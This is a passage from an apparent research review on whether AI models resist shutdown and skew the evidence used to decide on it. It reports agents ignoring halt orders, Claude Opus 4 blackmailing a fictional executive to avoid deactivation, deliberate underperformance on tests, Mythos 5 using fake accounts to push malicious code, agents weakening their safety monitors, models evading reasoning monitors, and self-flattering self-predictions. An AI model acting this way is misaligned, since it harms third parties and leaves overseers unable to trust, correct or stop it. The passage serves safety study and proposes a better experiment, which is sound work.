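| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored almost a quarter of unsigned shutdown requests, but it also ignored nearly all fake ones and stopped reliably once it could check who was asking. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore probably doubt about the source of the request.

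Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that it was. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi, warned that its computing budget was almost gone and ordered to stop, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In all three settings, models failed least often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits persistence with the task better than a wish to keep running, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, while a model that valued running for its own sake would still lose just as much by stopping.

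A model that persists may have worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and acted to prevent that, or it may simply have carried on. The second seems common. In 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model neither stopped nor formally postponed or refused. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports that none of 40 agents running on two OpenAI models obeyed a halt in the middle of a routine system check. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, finished the job, and only then mentioned the halt, sometimes with an apology. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped 80% of the time.

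An agent that just keeps working has no reason to tamper with a forecast. Disabling a shutdown script is more worrying because it is an extra step whose obvious use is to keep the work going.

Operators also don't need a model's cooperation to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that a model only produces requests, which ordinary software carries out, and people can halt that software by revoking a password or cutting a connection. But they first have to decide to stop the model, and the paper warns that the system can manipulate the evidence for that decision. When a forecast triggers the shutdown, the model's behavior before the order therefore matters more than its response to the order.

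### Pressure on the person who decides

In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the models tested had access to emails showing that the fictional man deciding their fate planned to deactivate them and was having an affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, every model tested tried to get round the plan, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the man cancelled the plan. Such a threat is meant to change how the decision maker responds, without altering the evidence or any forecast.

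The experiment also provides the best-known evidence for a more general preference to continue. In one version, the models had no assigned goal and learned that their replacement would share their aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the scenario.

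Another possible explanation is that the model is imitating fiction. Language models learn from many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A scenario with a secret affair, a deadline and an AI facing shutdown resembles those stories, and a model that continues it convincingly will write the threat. This explanation is less plausible when someone simply asks a model to stop during a bug-fixing session. Imitation could also still do harm, because the email would reach a real recipient.

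The researchers had deliberately removed the milder options. For example, if a model proposed emailing the chief executive, they added to the scenario that he was on a plane. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. A July 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, criticised many experiments of this kind for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated interpretations. The blackmail results show that models can behave this way when they have few other options, but they are not a reliable measure of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

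### Tests that decide what happens to a model

A model that deliberately does badly on a test is interfering with the evidence. In 2024 the evaluation company Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test after they had read a document saying that developers would remove their mathematical skills if they scored highly. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right. These models are now old, and they were threatened with retraining rather than shutdown, but this was an early demonstration that a language model may change its test results because of what people will do with them.

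In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tried to train models out of covert action by teaching them to reason from explicit rules against it. In their test scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognize evaluations more often than it mentions them. Apollo, which had early access to the model, concluded that this awareness made Apollo's tests less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning if researchers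 told it to try.

A model might also quietly do worse work because it had ethical doubts about the task. That would distort what its developers see, but it would not be evidence that the model was trying to keep running.

A forecaster can allow for open refusal much more easily than for work that is quietly worse than it should be, because people reading the results can see the refusal. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part.

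### Conduct in tests and conduct afterwards

A forecast can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the evidence, because a model may behave differently when it believes the situation is unreal. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but caused no real-world harm. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

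In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that clear statements that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attack. It also reports that the model never argued on invalid grounds that a target was real. UK AISI calls this one-sided error motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion lets the model continue the task.

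Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed those instructions would have made the same mistake through no fault of its own. That does not excuse Mythos 5 when it had clear evidence that its target was real.

None of this involved a forecast about the model, and persistence with the assigned task seems a better explanation than concern about shutdown. But the incident makes tests harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting an attack in a simulation as important evidence even if the model knew nobody could get hurt. The incident supports them, because a model that too readily decides its surroundings are fake may also do so in real use. Good conduct deserves more suspicion when the model recognises the test, since it may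 be behaving well only for that reason.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better, which could be due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The cause matters to a forecaster because improvements from better training should carry over to real use, while those from awareness of testing may not.

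More realistic tests help somewhat. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79 even with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from ordinary use. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. The model under test may still detect cues that the two judging models miss.

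Asking a model how it will behave is a poor way to predict its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models' descriptions of their own likely behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them how AI systems in general would behave worked just as well. The average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

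The errors also favoured the models, which predicted less harmful behaviour when a question was about themselves than when it was about a generic AI. An operator who relied on such answers would get a forecast biased towards continuation. A model could easily produce this bias without wanting to survive, since it may have learned to describe itself as well behaved in the same way it learned to be polite.

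OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety systems that monitored them.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have let a model influence a separate forecaster whose forecast decided whether that model was shut down. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding gap in their own work, where a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would receive a perfect score for compliance. They suggest that future tests let models affect whether and when the request arrives.

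A test of the full chain could give a model an ordinary job, let it edit the logs that a forecaster reads, and tell it that an alarming forecast will end its run. If it edited the logs misleadingly, researchers could change one condition at a time to find out why:

- Tell the model that the forecast decides nothing. If it edits the logs just as often, it is not doing so to avoid shutdown.
- Put accurate logs explicitly above finishing the job. If the editing stops, unclear priorities were probably to blame.
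- Schedule the shutdown for after the job, or promise that another model will complete it. A model that was protecting the task would then have no reason to interfere.
- Present the same choice in a dull maintenance report with no threats or villains. An imitation of fiction should become less common.

If a model kept editing the forecast through all the other changes to the setup, and stopped only when the forecast no longer affected whether the model would be shut down, that would be good evidence of a stable preference to continue. The model would have to believe what it was told each time, which is harder to arrange with models that suspect they are being tested.

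Even then, the result would apply only to goals the model received in its instructions. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model with a misaligned goal acquired in training might resist shutdown more strongly, and they propose shutdown tests on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.
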